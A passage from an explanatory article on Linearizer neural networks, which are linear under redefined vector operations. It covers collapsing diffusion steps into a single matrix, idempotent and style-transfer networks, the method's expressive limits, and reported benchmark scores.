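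This g also makes the earlier map F(x, y) = (2x, 3y + x²) linear. If w = y − x², the next value of w is 3y + x² − 4x² = 3w. In the coordinates (x, w), F is therefore a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 3, and we don't need the third coordinate.

To call f itself linear, we have to redefine addition and scaling. For any invertible g, let

u ⊕ v = g⁻¹(g(u) + g(v)) and c ⊙ u = g⁻¹(c·g(u)).

To add two inputs, we convert them to the new coordinates, add them there and convert the result back. Using g_x to define the operations on inputs and g_y to define those on outputs, we get

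f(u ⊕ v) = g_y⁻¹(A·g_x(u) + A·g_x(v)) = f(u) ⊕ f(v).

The same argument works for scaling, so f satisfies the definition of a linear map under the new operations. If g is the logarithm, then u ⊕ v is uv and c ⊙ u is uᶜ. Squaring is linear in this sense, because (uv)² = u²v². But the "zero vector" is now the number 1, and "adding" two photographs with a trained g may give a picture that looks nothing like the two overlaid.

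### Collapsing repeated steps

If both sides use the same g, applying a Linearizer twice gives

f(f(x)) = g⁻¹(A·g(g⁻¹(A·g(x)))) = g⁻¹(A²·g(x)).

The inner g and g⁻¹ cancel, so N applications need only the matrix Aᴺ. In the example, three applications of F multiply x by 8 and w by 27. The point (1, 2) has w = 1, so we get x = 8 and w = 27, which gives y = 27 + 64 = 91. Applying F three times directly also gives (8, 91).

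Berman and colleagues used this to speed up image generation. Their generator is closely related to a diffusion model, which normally runs a large network at each of many small steps. If the network is a Linearizer and each step uses the new addition and scaling, a step of size Δ multiplies the vector z = g(x) by I + ΔA_t, where A_t is the matrix for time t. After training, these I + ΔA_t matrices can be multiplied across hundreds of steps into a single matrix B. To generate an image, the model computes g⁻¹(B·g(noise)).

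The collapse is exact, so it doesn't change the error from using finite steps. Suppose z is a single number, A_t is always −1 and there are ten steps of size 0.1. Each step multiplies z by 0.9, so B is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, whereas infinitely small steps would give 0.368. Using more steps, or a more accurate stepping rule, brings B closer to 0.368 without slowing generation.

*Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* extends the method to networks with only a one-sided inverse. The collapse requires only that converting from the new coordinates to an image and back changes nothing. Converting an image to the new coordinates and back may lose information, so g can compress its input.

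Properties of the matrix also carry over to the network. If A² = A, then f(f(x)) = f(x) for every input, including those far from the training data. Berman and colleagues used this to build a network that maps any picture towards a chosen kind of image and leaves its own outputs unchanged. They also built a style-transfer network in which the style determines the matrix, so mixing two matrices mixes their styles.

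### Where the nonlinearity goes

A Linearizer's nonlinearity is all in g_x and g_y, so we have to understand them before we can learn much from the matrix A. For example, the SVD of A gives input and output directions for f, but they are straight and perpendicular only in the new coordinates. In pixel space, one of them could be a complicated curve.

Berman and colleagues prove that a Linearizer can fit any finite dataset to any desired accuracy, provided the inputs have at least two dimensions. In their proof, the first invertible network places the training inputs along a line, the matrix preserves their positions on it, and the second network moves each one to its target. This matrix depends only on the numbers of inputs and outputs, so a Linearizer can fit a dataset even when its matrix contains no other information about the data.

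Even if a Linearizer can fit a dataset, some networks can't be reproduced on all inputs by any Linearizer. The toy network from earlier sections returns 0 throughout the wedge where both hidden units are off. A Linearizer with two inputs and one output can return a given value only along a curve, unless it returns the same value everywhere, because g_x only bends the straight lines on which A·z is constant. So no choice of g_x, g_y and A reproduces the toy network exactly. Lifting avoids this restriction by allowing more coordinates, including the hidden units, but as we saw, we learn nothing new by using those.

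Linearizers are therefore mainly a way to build new networks, though Berman and colleagues also trained some to imitate existing encoders that had learned to separate properties such as shape and position in simple pictures. The copies scored about as well as the originals on tests of this separation, and on one measure a copy scored 0.69 where its original scored 0.59. As with the MNIST classifiers, even a better score means that the copy doesn't behave exactly like the original.

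Other tests suggest that the design can be competitive on modest tasks. A Linearizer identified attributes such as glasses and blond hair in photographs of faces with 87.6% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for a ResNet-50. In weather prediction, its squared error fell between those of two established transformer-based forecasting models. However, invertible networks are harder to train than ordinary ones, and Berman and colleagues had not yet scaled any application to the most demanding benchmarks.
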